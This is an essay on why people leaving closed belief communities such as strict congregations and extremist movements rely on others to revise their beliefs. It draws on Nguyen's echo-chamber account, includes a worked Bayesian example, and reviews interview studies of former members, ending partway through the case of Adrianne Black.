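# Why people leaving insular belief communities need others to revise their beliefs

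## What it means to leave a closed community of belief

Some communities are held together by shared beliefs and a distrust of people who do not hold them. Strict religious congregations, new religious movements, extremist political movements and circles of conspiracy believers can all work this way. People regularly leave such communities, and sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have studied how they do it. Many former members say that someone outside the community made the change possible, and many still notice old beliefs and reactions in themselves years later.

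Ruth is thirty and belongs to a small, strict congregation that her aunt brought her into. Nearly everyone she knows is a member. The congregation has taught her that friendship with outsiders leads to the devil and that newspaper articles about the group are "apostate lies". After a meeting with the elders, she reads the written record, and it does not match what she remembers anyone saying. She cannot ask her friends, because members report one another's doubts. She would not believe an outsider. If she left, her aunt would stop speaking to her. So she keeps attending and wonders whether her memory is wrong.

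Ruth is a composite whose circumstances come from testimony in the Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), the report of an Australian inquiry that received 291 submissions and 317 responses to an anonymous questionnaire. She joined through a friend or family member, as did 38% of the questionnaire's respondents (Parliament of Victoria, *Impact of high-control groups revealed*, 2025). An inquiry into harm presumably attracts people whom a group has harmed, so Ruth represents those people rather than the average member.

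### The groups and the words for them

An insular belief community is a group whose members share core beliefs, mix mostly with one another and learn to distrust what outsiders tell them. A high-demand group expects much of its members' time, loyalty or money, or controls much of their conduct, and makes it hard to leave. Ruth's congregation is both, but a group can be one without the other. A conspiracy forum may ask its members only to agree, while a monastic order can fill a person's whole life without teaching distrust of outsiders.

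Closed communities of belief include new religious movements, strict religions and extremist movements. Harvey's *Abuse in New Religious Movements* uses a recent definition from the scholars Singler and Barker, in which new religious movements have a first generation of converts, a leader with charismatic authority, and beliefs and practices outside the mainstream. Jehovah's Witnesses, many of whom grew up in the faith, fit better under strict religion. Extremist movements are included because they can also demand great personal sacrifices from their members, although only a small proportion of the groups people call cults ever turned violent.

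This section says "closed community of belief" rather than "cult" because "cult" has a long history as an accusation. Harvey traces its use for a bad religion to nineteenth-century Protestant attacks on Mormons, Spiritualists and others, and its wider spread to alarm about the spiritual movements that young people joined in the 1960s. Academics then split into two camps. Scholars in "cultic studies", many of them psychologists and counsellors, keep the word because its negative sense marks manipulation and abuse. They apply it to street gangs and terrorist organisations as well as religions. Scholars of new religious movements, many of them sociologists and historians, answer that the label denies members' agency and has helped governments justify excessive force, as in the 1993 siege of the Branch Davidian compound at Waco.

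A simpler problem is that "cult" has no agreed meaning. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) point out in *The C Word* that speakers may use it to refer to a controlling environment, strange beliefs, a deceitful leader, or merely the wrong theology. They would still accept its use by survivors of abuse who find that it helps them describe what happened.

The term "high-demand group" is also disputed. Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, traces it to Dean Kelley's 1972 book on why conservative churches were growing, which used "high demand movements" as an ideal type, a simplified model for organising data. By 1979 anti-cult campaigners had adopted the phrase as a more persuasive substitute for "cult", and Laycock argues that it can make the old prejudice look like expertise. The Victorian inquiry rejected "cult" as a legal term, wrote instead of "coercive high-control groups", and insisted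 that the issue was behaviour, not belief. Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns for minority religions, still called the new category the old stereotype under another name. The objection has force when the term implies a judgement, but less when it only describes a group's demands, since anyone can ask how many hours and how much money the group takes and what happens to people who leave. In that descriptive sense, a contented monastery may also be high-demand.

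The term "brainwashing" poses a different sort of problem because it assumes that leavers need other people. It implies that a group has taken over someone's mind and that somebody outside must free it. From the 1970s to the 1990s, American families followed roughly that reasoning when they turned to "deprogrammers", who abducted members and tried to argue them out of their faith.

The best-known evidence against brainwashing theory comes from the sociologist Eileen Barker, who studied conversion to the Unification Church in the early 1980s. Most people who attended the church's recruitment workshops did not convert, and many of those who did soon left. Defenders of the concept reply that critics misrepresent it. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, quote the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who argues that brainwashing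 has nothing to do with overthrowing free will and that its subjects are unfree only in the sense that social constraints make everyone unfree. Opponents such as Dick Anthony hold that brainwashing theories do assert a loss of free will, and that no observation could refute such a claim. Kent and Lindquist attribute part of the dispute to the use of one word for both a programme of isolation, forced confession and intense study and the state of mind that its leaders want to produce. A group can run such a programme without producing that state of mind.

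The sociologist Janja Lalich's idea of "bounded choice" falls between the view that members are "brainwashed" and the view that they are "free". Lalich, who spent years in a political group called the Democratic Workers Party, holds that members still choose and are responsible for what they do, but that the group has narrowed and distorted their choices. Barker reached a similar view in later work, after interviewing a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed as a suicide bomber. She concluded that social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to an almost irresistible degree. The constraint therefore varies from group to group and from person to person. Still, most high-demand groups have a high turnover, according to an article on "cult careers" from CREST, a British research centre on security threats. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that members stay until someone rescues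 them.

### Leaving, revising and losing the habits

Turnover figures count people who stopped taking part but do not record what they went on to believe. Disengagement means ceasing to take part in a group, with or without a change of mind. Belief revision means giving up, weakening or replacing what the group taught, including what it taught about whom to trust. Trained habits and feelings, such as flinching at a forbidden word, may outlast both membership and belief. Knott (2024), in *Can a case be made for "unlearning" in the study of religions?*, draws on interviews and memoirs by religious leavers and warns that leaving and unlearning are different, though hard to distinguish in any one life.

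Some doubters stay in their community. Simon Cottee interviewed thirty-five people in the United States, Canada and Britain who had given up Islam. Some told their families. Others hid it and kept pretending to pray or fast; one woman found it humiliating to put on a hijab for family visits. Those who hid it had left in belief but not in conduct. The reasons for staying need not be doctrinal. A member may have a spouse, children, a job and a house inside the group, and a second CREST article, on leaving high-demand religions, adds the embarrassment of admitting to a mistake about one's whole life.

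People who leave but still believe are easier to overlook. A group that expels someone for misconduct ends that person's membership without changing their beliefs. Others gradually stop attending meetings, and their convictions weaken only later, if at all. Some remain on the margin for years, sympathetic to the group but wary of parts of it. According to CREST's article, these people sometimes reform a group from within.

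Ali Millar's memoir of leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses, one of Knott's main cases, is harder to classify. Millar had left, divorced, married an outsider and outwardly rejected the movement's teaching. But when a missile brought down a Malaysia Airlines flight over Ukraine in 2014, she found herself convinced that the Great Tribulation, the catastrophe that Witnesses expect before the end of the world, had begun, and she then had a breakdown. She may never have really given up the belief, or a trained fear may have taken the form of a belief for a while. It is unclear from the memoir which is true, and perhaps impossible to establish. Other cases are milder and clearer, such as those of Cottee's interviewees who were quite secure in their unbelief but still caught themselves saying "Inshallah".

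What people say they believe is also weak evidence of what they think, especially when they are under pressure. In the 1990s deprogrammers abducted Jason Scott, a member of a Pentecostal church, and spent five days attacking his beliefs. He got free by pretending they had changed his mind.

Belief revision can also be partial. Ruth might stop expecting the end of the world and still be unable to trust a social worker, because suspicion of official bodies often persists after people leave. People who grew up in a group also have no earlier views to go back to. The Victorian inquiry notes that children born into such groups have no prior identity to recover when they leave and must build one, often as adults.

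### Bubbles and echo chambers

How hard it is to revise one's beliefs depends partly on how a community keeps other views out. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two ways this happens. An epistemic bubble is a social structure that lacks relevant voices, by accident or by selection. Someone who gets all her news from like-minded friends lives in one. She may be badly informed, but she has no particular reason to dismiss an outsider when she meets one.

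An echo chamber is a social structure whose members may hear outside views but have learned in advance to discount them. To belong, a person must accept certain core beliefs, including reasons to trust insiders a great deal and outsiders very little.

Many writers use "bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably or leave them undefined, and *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* argues that this makes their findings impossible to compare. A single community can be both. Ruth's congregation is a bubble because it discourages outside reading, and an echo chamber because it has already told her what to think of any outside article she does see. Access to outside reading might solve the first problem, but the second is a matter of trust, so Nguyen proposes that a trusted outsider can help people leave.

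Neither term implies that the insiders are wrong. In Nguyen's example, an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to believe that most people around him were corrupt and hostile to the truth. Justified distrust can be hard to tell from manufactured distrust from the inside. Leaving also does not guarantee better beliefs, since a person can leave one echo chamber for another.

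### What another person might supply

Suppose Ruth gets to know a colleague who has never belonged to her congregation. He might give her testimony she can trust, test her reasoning, offer belonging to replace what she stands to lose, or recognize the person she is becoming.

Ruth must rely on testimony because she cannot check for herself much of what she would need to know. She was not present at the group's founding, and she cannot find out on her own whether outsiders in general are wicked. Everyone depends on other people's word for most of what they know, so she must choose whose word to take.

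Testing someone's reasoning is a different kind of help, and it may require no new facts. The colleague might ask why the elders' record should count for more than her own memory, and wait for the answer. Few leavers seem to get this help at the start. Cottee's interviewees seldom shared their early doubts, and found other people reluctant to discuss them. Millar did much of this testing in writing, after joining a creative writing class while she was still attending meetings where members shunned her. That suggests a person can do some of it alone by writing, although the class also put her in touch with outsiders.

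Belonging affects belief indirectly, by reducing what a person stands to lose by doubting. One of Cottee's interviewees said they most missed the friendships and the sense of unity. A spare room and a standing invitation to dinner may allow someone to consider a doctrine false who could not have risked it before, though neither is evidence about the doctrine. They would do the same for someone being recruited into another closed group.

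Recognition is the least obvious of the four. Someone who has been a Jehovah's Witness or a party cadre for twenty years has to change how other people see her as well as how she sees herself. For some of Cottee's interviewees, the decisive moment was saying "I am not a Muslim" aloud to a friend or relative. According to CREST's article on leaving, people who leave sectarian groups most often rebuild their identities and social circles among other former members, who already know what the old life was like.

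Knott borrows a related scheme from the learning theorist Etienne Wenger, who divides social learning into meaning, practice, community and identity. Community and identity correspond closely to belonging and recognition, and meaning roughly covers testimony and reasoning. Practice has no counterpart among these four, which may mean that good company and good arguments alone will not undo a habit.

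Ruth need not get all of this from one person. A brother outside the community may give her a place to stay without offering any arguments, and a historian she never meets may supply the testimony. Separating these functions also lets us ask which of them a book, a notebook or a chatbot could perform.

### How strong a claim

The claim that people who leave need others can mean that they cannot revise their beliefs without others, that others usually help, or that others decide which beliefs replace the old ones. Different evidence is relevant to each meaning.

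The strongest version of the claim is that leaving strictly requires other people, and one clear case of someone who got out alone would refute it. Clear cases are scarce because "alone" is hard to define. The claim is close to trivial if a library book counts as another person's help, and probably false if only a living companion does, since many people drift out of groups without anyone in particular drawing them away. Knott writes that unlearning is "never solely an individual journey", but also that people generally face it alone, with no formal resources to guide them. Both can be true because the other people in a leaver's life include those pulling her back. Millar's mother, for example, mattered enormously to her leaving, mainly because she gave Millar a reason to stay.

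The claim that others usually help means that people with a friend outside are more likely to revise their beliefs, or do so sooner or with less pain. CREST's article on leaving takes this view, and says that many people find it easier to go when they have a friend or relative who would take them in. Stories from people who left cannot establish the claim, however many there are, because they omit everyone who had a kind friend outside and stayed. Testing it requires comparing people who had such a friend with people who didn't.

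The idea that others decide the replacement beliefs is independent of both. Ruth could lose her faith alone and then take her next opinions from whoever befriends her. CREST's article on cult careers describes something like this in leavers' accounts of life inside the group, which grow darker when the people around them disapprove of it. Scholars of new religious movements long distrusted former members' testimony, partly because those who speak in public tend to have had the worst experiences. Harvey and other scholars now think this suspicion went too far. Still, when a former member says that an outsider made the change possible, that outsider may have helped shape how she tells the story.

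## Why distrust of outsiders makes beliefs hard to revise alone

Even if Ruth's colleague is honest, patient and well informed, she might still learn nothing from him about her congregation, because she has no reason to believe him. Nguyen's account of echo chambers explains how this can happen to someone who thinks carefully, and why thinking harder may not help.

### How a careful person goes further wrong

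The argument starts from the premise that everyone depends on testimony, which Nguyen takes from the philosopher John Hardwig. Even a climatologist who analyses Arctic core samples has to trust statisticians, chemists and whoever wrote the software. So when members of closed groups take things on trust, they are doing what everyone does.

The leaders of an echo chamber can exploit this dependence. The philosopher Endre Begby calls one way of doing this "evidential preemption", in which a speaker makes a claim and warns that other people will deny it. *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) quotes one of Begby's examples, from 2015, in which the American television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers that President Obama would blame falling wages on an inherited recession, then gave a different explanation without arguing against Obama's. An elder does much the same by telling Ruth that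 her workmates will call the congregation a cult.

Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, starts from the idea that a listener who is justified in taking someone's word is also justified in assuming that the speaker based the view on a large and fair sample of the evidence. If so, the elder's warning sounds like it comes from someone who has already considered the objection and rejected it, so Ruth hears nothing new when a workmate raises it. Begby thinks this can affect what it is rational for her to believe, as well as how she is likely to react.

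Nguyen adds that opposition can even count in the group's favour. He imagines a leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will make them call the members lunatics. When outsiders do call them lunatics, the leader's prediction has come true, which gives the followers some reason to trust the next one. Nguyen writes that every plausible real echo chamber he has come across includes some version of this.

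A teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to a group that distrusts outsiders will share the group's views about whom to trust. The teenager has done nothing wrong, since small children are right to believe the adults around them. The teenager looks for new sources, investigates people who claim to be experts, and rejects those who seem unreliable given everything they have learned so far. But they learned it from the group, so each investigation discredits another outsider and slightly increases their trust in whoever gave the warning. Looking back, the teenager would believe they had inquired carefully and independently.

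People outside closed groups also judge unwelcome evidence by what they already believe. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly discusses experiments in which people with opposed views read the same mixed evidence and then disagreed more. They had paid more attention to the evidence against their views than to the evidence for them, and people who search an argument for flaws are more likely to find one.

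Philosophers disagree about how far to blame the teenager. Quassim Cassam, whom Nguyen criticises, explains conspiracy belief by defects of character such as gullibility. Nguyen puts much of the responsibility on the setting, which makes normally good habits of inquiry unreliable. Begby similarly argues in *Prejudice* that in a sufficiently warped setting "there may just be no rational path to true belief". By contrast, Simion argues in *Resistance to Evidence* that people are obliged to update on evidence that is available and undefeated, and that resisting easily available evidence is a malfunction. The two sides may disagree less about the teenager than they seem to, since a warning from one's parents might defeat a stranger's evidence.

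### A worked example

How much an outsider's denial should change a believer's mind depends on how much she trusts him. Suppose Ruth gives the group's doctrine, H, a probability of 0.9, and an outsider tells her that H is false. She thinks he is either reliable or hostile. A reliable outsider denies H with probability 0.9 if it is false and 0.1 if it is true. A hostile one denies it with probability 0.9 either way, so his denial gives her no evidence about H.

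The calculation assumes that H and the outsider's reliability are independent before he speaks, so learning about one would not change Ruth's probability for the other. There are four possibilities, because H is either true or false and the outsider is either reliable or hostile. Ruth gives each possibility a weight by multiplying her probability that H is true (or false), her probability that he is reliable (or hostile), and the chance of a denial in that case. The four weights add up to the overall chance of a denial. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, her revised probability for a hypothesis is the sum of the weights that fit it divided by that total.

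| | Prior trust 0.1 | Prior trust 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| H true, outsider reliable | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072 |
| H true, outsider hostile | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162 |
| H false, outsider reliable | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 |
| H false, outsider hostile | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018 |
| Overall chance of a denial | 0.828 | 0.324 |
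| New probability of H | 0.738 ÷ 0.828 ≈ 0.89 | 0.234 ÷ 0.324 ≈ 0.72 |
| New trust in the outsider | 0.018 ÷ 0.828 ≈ 0.02 | 0.144 ÷ 0.324 ≈ 0.44 |

Ruth hears the same sentence and follows the same rule whether her trust starts low or high. When it starts low, her belief in the doctrine hardly changes, but she loses nearly four-fifths of her trust. When it starts high, both her belief and her trust fall.

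Hearing from more outsiders might help, depending on how Ruth thinks they are connected. If she treats each outsider's reliability as independent of the others', it takes 24 denials to bring her confidence in H below one half when her trust in each is 0.1, and only two when it is 0.8. But if she believes that outsiders are all reliable or all hostile together, and her trust starts at 0.1, no number of denials will bring her confidence below 0.89. Nguyen observes that conspiracy theories often have this effect, because they lead believers to treat many independent witnesses as a single source. Members can make the opposite mistake about their own side. If sixty people repeat whatever the elders say, Ruth has heard one piece of testimony, and some of her initial 0.9 confidence may come from counting it as sixty.

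In this example, a denial never makes Ruth more confident of the doctrine. It could do so only if she thought outsiders were more likely to attack H if it were true, as a group might teach by saying that the world only persecutes the truth. Suppose hostile outsiders deny H with probability 0.95 when it is true and 0.5 when it is false, and her trust is again 0.1. One denial then raises her confidence in H from 0.9 to about 0.94. A warning therefore needs stronger assumptions to make criticism count as support than to neutralise it, and some groups may only manage to neutralise it.

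Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that even two ideally rational agents can disagree more after learning the same evidence, and that an endless stream of shared evidence does not guarantee that they will avoid polarization.

### Starting again

Nguyen looks for a solution in what Kelly calls the commutativity of evidence, the principle that the order in which a person acquires evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe. In Kelly's example, two equally reliable authorities contradict each other. Someone who believes the first and dismisses the second as misleading will end up with whichever view she happened to hear first, even if she chose whom to consult first by tossing a coin. The teenager is in a similar position. If they had grown up elsewhere and met the group later, they would probably have found its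 doctrines implausible, even with the same total evidence.

The calculation in the table respects Kelly's principle, since multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the teenager's mistake must be in the figure of 0.1. That figure came from the parents, and the teenager treats it as settled when outsiders start to speak, instead of asking again how much trust the parents deserved. Someone who hears two families call each other liars, and knows nothing else about either, should end up undecided whichever family spoke first.

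Nguyen's remedy is to undo the effect of the order in which the teenager acquired their beliefs. The teenager cannot do this one belief at a time, because they would judge each belief by others from the same source. They would have to suspend all their beliefs at once, especially those about whom to trust, and begin collecting evidence again. Nguyen calls this a social epistemic reboot.

Descartes had a similar worry about the falsehoods he had accepted as a child. He resolved to discard his beliefs and accept again only what he could be certain of, without relying on anyone else. Nguyen also proposes discarding one's beliefs, but without demanding certainty or refusing to trust anyone. A person who reboots socially may assume that things are as they seem and believe what people say until there is a reason not to, but may not start out trusting a parent more than a stranger.

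The social version is more practical, since nobody can form a usable picture of the world without testimony. But it assumes that a stranger's word is worth something before you know anything about them, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares hearing a sports result from a friend you know to be reliable with hearing it from a stranger. You are clearly justified in believing the friend, but it is much less clear whether you are justified in believing the stranger.

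Nguyen himself calls the proposed reboot "something of a fantasy". It may be psychologically impossible, or at least more than we can reasonably ask of anyone. A member also has no apparent reason to attempt it, because throwing out all one's beliefs makes sense only if something seems badly wrong with them, and the member already has a clear and coherent explanation for whatever outsiders say. Nguyen does think people can manage something like it, and gives the example of Derek Black, a former white nationalist who spent years rebuilding a worldview.

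The reboot is also hard to carry out at home. If the teenager can reach forty people in the group and only one outside it, giving each of them an equal hearing will mostly rebuild the old beliefs. The teenager would need to go elsewhere, or at least read something from outside the group. Even a successful reboot therefore depends on information from other people, though the teenager need not know them.

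### How a trusted outsider could supply a reason

Ruth's congregation has told her that outsiders are hostile. If she gets to know one who plainly is not, she learns this from her own dealings with him, without having to take anyone's word for it. The elders were wrong about him, so they may be wrong about other outsiders too, and she might begin to wonder why they warned her. That gives her a reason to re-examine whom she trusts, which the reboot lacked. If the same man had told her a fact about the group's history a year earlier, before she knew him well, she would have dismissed it as an outsider's lie.

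Suppose the colleague has occasional chances to help Ruth that require some sacrifice. A reliable person would take nine in ten of these chances, while a hostile person would take five in ten to keep up appearances. If her trust starts at 0.1 and he helps her six times, it rises to about 0.79. His denial of H would then change her belief in H nearly as much as it does in the right-hand column of the table. But if the elders have taught her that outsiders use kindness as bait, so that she expects hostile people to help as often as reliable ones, his help leaves her trust at 0.1.

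By this arithmetic, Ruth would end up with the same beliefs if the colleague denied the doctrine first and was kind afterwards. In practice, she would probably have stopped having lunch with him once he denied it. Nguyen admits that it is very hard to say how anyone could reliably build this kind of trust, and leaves the question for future work.

### Objections

Butzer accepts that warnings like O'Reilly's persuade people but denies that the warning itself gives anyone a reason to dismiss later evidence. If you ask a passer-by for the time and she says that other people may tell you it is four o'clock, but it is two, you should trust her less than if she had just said two. Her warning is evidence that others disagree, and a rational listener ought to take it into account immediately. Encountering the disagreement later may do little to change the listener's belief, but only because the listener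 has already allowed for it.

On this view, a warning works only if the listener already has good reason to trust the speaker more than the people he warns against. A professor of constitutional law can effectively warn you about what people in bars will say of a Supreme Court decision. The same warning would not work from a random pedestrian, or from the professor if it were about other professors of constitutional law. Begby has since conceded some cases, including one of Kelly's in which a coin toss decides which of two experts a person hears first. He still defends the case of a listener who has good reason to trust one speaker and knows nothing about the other. Butzer replies that even this listener should become slightly less confident as soon as she hears the warning.

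Butzer seems to be right about ideal listeners, but the objection weakens Nguyen's argument only to a limited extent. A child trusts parents more than strangers, and so will discount what strangers say whether or not the parents' warning adds anything. The objection mainly changes the source of the problem from the warning to the trust that preceded it.

Butzer imagines an O'Reilly viewer who trusts another host, Sean Hannity, even more. If Hannity disagrees with O'Reilly, O'Reilly's warning won't discredit him, so a respected member who dissents may get past a defence that would stop any outsider.

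Another critic, Benjamin Elzinga, argues in *Echo Chambers and Audio Signal Processing* that distrust of outsiders helps sustain echo chambers but does not define them. He models them as social networks in which beliefs grow stronger as members repeat them to one another. If he is right, one friend outside may matter less than how many of the people Ruth sees every day repeat the doctrine to her.

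Simulations also suggest that distrust can develop without a leader encouraging it. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* describes a model by O'Connor and Weatherall in which all the agents try to find the truth, do their own research and share their results with everyone, but give less weight to evidence from agents whose beliefs are further from their own. The population is then very likely to split, with one camp firmly believing something false and no longer trusting the other. In another model, by Hahn and colleagues, agents who all began undecided could end up in an echo chamber only because of their position in the network. Because these are simulated agents following a simple rule, the results show that such a split is possible, but not how often it happens among people.

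The same article objects that *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* can find only one blameless case in Nguyen's paper, the child raised inside, although people who join later probably make up more of the membership. This objection is fair, and it affects how widely the argument applies. Someone who joined as an adult may not need a full reboot, because she has earlier beliefs to go back to and perhaps an old friend whose word she once trusted without hesitation.

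Carey and Ventham, in *There is no fresh air*, argue that the concept of an echo chamber is too broad. They draw four features from the literature, which are a social group, a shared core belief, repetition of that belief, and a habit of crediting insiders and discrediting outsiders. They then find all four in a university chemistry class, an LGBT club and the regular customers of a corner shop. The chemistry students explain away a classmate's doubts about science by saying he has been watching untrustworthy videos. The club treats people hostile to its values as unreliable, and Nguyen himself admits to discounting the moral views of anyone who favours sexual orientation conversion therapy. Carey and Ventham think people need such filters, since a group that reopened every question would never get anything done. They cite a 1944 American sabotage manual that recommends reopening the last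 meeting's decisions as a way to cripple an organisation.

This is a good reason not to use "echo chamber" as an accusation, but a weaker objection to the claim that distrust can make beliefs hard to revise. The chemistry students distrust outsiders on a few subjects, can run many of the experiments themselves, and presumably have friends who study something else. Ruth distrusts nearly everyone outside on nearly everything that matters to her. If everybody lives in some echo chamber, we should ask how many ways of checking its beliefs each one leaves open. Carey and Ventham accept the philosopher Meredith Sheeks's related point that nobody can know whether a bubble is a good one without leaving it for at least a while. They deny only that a sensible person has to find this out about every bubble they inhabit.

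### Whether it has to be an outsider

Nguyen claims that a trusted outsider might make a member aware of her situation, but he does not argue that nothing else could. His statement that mere exposure to outside information will have no effect is too strong as a general rule. Even a denial Ruth distrusted moved her slightly, and arguments from chatbots have weakened some conspiracy believers' beliefs. A trusted outsider would not always be enough either, because a member may trust a friend's honesty completely and still think he has been deceived.

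Distrust of outsiders blocks evidence that comes through them, but a member can see a prediction fail for herself. Suppose the elders announce that the world will end by a certain date, and Ruth thinks this has a probability of 0.95 if the doctrine is true and 0.05 if it is false. When the date passes, her probability that the doctrine is true falls from 0.9 to about 0.32, whatever she thinks of outsiders. The elders can limit this drop if they get to her with an explanation. If she comes to think that a true doctrine had an even chance of getting the date wrong, her probability falls only to about 0.83. She can also make up such excuses herself, but it is easier when everyone around her is making the same one.

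Personal experience can work in the same way, as one of Nguyen's own examples shows. Believers in the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory thought that a pizza restaurant, Comet Ping Pong, housed a child trafficking ring. One of them, Edgar Welch, forced his way in with an assault rifle to investigate, concluded that it held no child slaves, and gave himself up to the police. He had seen the evidence himself, so he didn't need a trusted outsider to convince him. The members of his online forum had only his testimony, and by then he counted as an outsider. They decided that he was a paid actor.

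Most doctrines are harder to check than the contents of a restaurant. Ruth cannot inspect the group's founding or the end of the world, but she can compare what its leaders have told her at different times. If their statements contradict each other, she will find it hard to blame outsiders, because both statements came from people she trusts.

The mismatch between the elders' written record and Ruth's memory of the meeting is nearly such a case, but one of the two sources is Ruth herself, and a group can also teach its members to distrust themselves. If she has learned that doubts come from the devil, she will distrust her memory as she distrusts outsiders, and the same calculation applies. The less she trusts her memory, the less she can learn from it about the elders, and each time it conflicts with their account, she trusts it even less. An outsider could encourage her to take her memory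 seriously, but he was not at the meeting. Another member who was there could best confirm it, but members report one another's doubts.

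## What former members say outsiders did for them

A trusted outsider could give Ruth a reason to think again. To find out how often people who leave groups like hers had such a person, and when, researchers have mostly interviewed former members. In most of the accounts they collected, problems inside the group came first, and outsiders became important once the member was already doubting or had left.

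### How leaving tends to begin

For *Leaving ideological groups behind*, Harris, Gringart and Drake (2018) interviewed 27 people who had left cults, white supremacist groups, strict religious or political groups, outlaw motorcycle clubs and military special forces. Membership in all of these groups tends to crowd out the rest of a person's identity. The researchers used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. *A Model of Psychological Disengagement* (Harris, 2012) presents an earlier version of the result, based on 25 interviews.

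The model has five stages, which Harris calls threat, discrepancy, management, physical disengagement and ex-member. The threat is usually a grievance: a relationship breaks down, a leader ignores the group's own rules, or the group demands something the member does not want to do. Members take the problem to others in the group and get a disappointing answer, which opens a discrepancy between how they see themselves and what belonging seems to require. They may manage this for a long time while still attending. Some come to see themselves as unlike the typical member, some take up goals the group cannot offer, and some treat each new failing as proof that they were right. Then they leave, and some event often hastens their departure. Afterwards they feel relief, then grief, and then settle into an identity that includes the past.

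After his wife took up with another man, one member of a strict religious group had to live with them both. He went to the group's leaders, who offered him Bible study. Later he built a career, earned his own money and made friends at work who were outside the group. He said that once he had these friends, he knew he could cope and had the strength to "research things". He met them after his first disappointment but before he examined the group's claims, and he does not mention any argument they made. They seem to have mattered because he could now cope with finding out that the group was wrong.

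Similarly, a former biker told Harris that his club kept phoning to say somebody needed to be "sorted out", and that he disliked being the one who did it. He had meanwhile made friends at a martial arts gym, and the more he trained, the less he wanted to do what the club asked. Harris thinks outside company can influence people this way without their noticing.

By contrast, interviewees who left only because of outside pressure from family commitments or police attention still identified with the group and wished they could go back. They had left without revising their beliefs much. Harris concludes that people detach psychologically only if the group itself has disillusioned them.

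In *Disaffiliation from a New Religious Movement*, Coates (2013) studied 23 former members of 11 groups and found two patterns. About half had fairly minor doubts, mostly over organisational changes or inconsistent teachings. They generally settled these doubts privately and stayed committed, then left when "alternate discourses" or other "identity resources" became available, which roughly means another way of making sense of things or another kind of person to be. The rest described a clash between the group's demand for conformity and their own autonomy, and left because membership had worn them out.

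Thinking by themselves seems to have kept the people with minor doubts in their communities. They found an answer to each doubt, as Nguyen's teenager would, until something from outside gave them a different answer. But a book can supply an alternate discourse as well as a friend can, so Coates's finding does not establish that they needed other people. The people who left out of exhaustion may also have recognized it without an outsider's help.

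### Kindness from people they had learned to hate

*Hate Exhaustion, Emotional Support, and Desistance From White Supremacist Groups* (Gould, 2021) is also mainly about exhaustion. Gould interviewed six women and six men in the United States and Canada who had spent an average of twelve years in groups such as the Ku Klux Klan and neo-Nazi skinhead gangs. Most had joined because they were lonely and wanted support, and several adopted the ideology only afterwards. The groups supported them only if they constantly displayed hatred and avoided outsiders. Four members of one woman's group beat her so badly for suspected disloyalty that she needed months of physiotherapy.

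Gould's interviewees gave three overlapping reasons for leaving. They were tired of hating people, they had doubts about the ideology, and nearly all had had a good experience with someone from a group they had learned to hate. A man whom Gould calls Steve was in hospital after a fight, wearing a swastika shirt, when an Orthodox Jewish doctor treated him without mentioning his politics. Another, called Vince, rented a flat from a Turkish Muslim, who paid him to repair a computer and kept offering him food. Vince waited about six months for the man to "rip off the mask", but he never did.

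Members who have learned to see outsiders' kindness as bait usually expect a trap to follow. Vince expected one, and each month that passed without it weakened his expectation a little. But he was already leaving, and he took the experience as confirmation that he had been right to go. Steve told Gould that he had probably never believed in Nazism very deeply. Neither man is a clear case of a committed believer whom kindness converted.

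These encounters were also brief. Steady support came only after people had left, and it took years to replace what they had lost. Many had no one to turn to while leaving and relied on charities, usually homeless shelters. Employers and landlords turned them away because of their tattoos or reputation. All twelve said that losing everyone at once was the hardest part and that lingering ideas troubled them less. They believed that many people who go back do so because they cannot stand going through this period alone. All twelve also said that the support they had at the time of the interview was the best of their lives.

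Contact with people from the hated groups was not enough by itself. Some of Gould's interviewees had friends or lovers from those groups while they were still active, and ignored the contradiction.

The National Institute of Justice's *Domestic Radicalization and Deradicalization* (2022) describes a larger study, in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, interviewed 24 former extremists, ten relatives and two friends about 32 cases. Of these cases, 24 were white supremacist and eight were Islamist. Other people had helped 22 of the extremists to leave, including friends, partners, children, journalists, therapists, clergy, school officials, former extremists and people who were still extremists. In 19 cases, somebody had tried to help and failed.

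These two figures add up to more than 32, so at least nine people must have had both a failed attempt and a successful one. RAND's *Violent Extremism in America* stresses reaching someone at the right time and place, which would explain how the same person could reject one helper and accept another. It would also fit the other studies, since a helper who arrives before any disillusionment has few doubts to build on. According to the report, many of the former extremists left after disillusionment or burnout, and heavy-handed action by the authorities had made some of them more extreme.

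### Adrianne Black

In the best-documented case, outsiders became involved before the member had much doubt. She was Derek Black, Nguyen's example of a person who managed something like a social epistemic reboot. Black now goes by Adrianne and uses "she", according to the Jewish Book Council. Her father, Don Black, had led the Ku Klux Klan and founded Stormfront, for years the largest racist website in the world. Her godfather was David Duke, another former Klan leader. Her parents schooled her at home, she gave her first television interview for the cause at ten, and by the time she went to college the movement regarded her as its future leader.

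Black chose New College of Florida, a small, liberal public college, partly because it was cheap. She told New Jersey Jewish News, in *The Klansman's Son*, that she did not mind hearing opposing arguments, since she expected them to make her own stronger. At first the other students did not know who she was, and she made friends, some of them Jewish. When they found out, many wanted nothing more to do with her. They argued publicly about whether she should be there, and activists shut the college down for a day of protest against racism.

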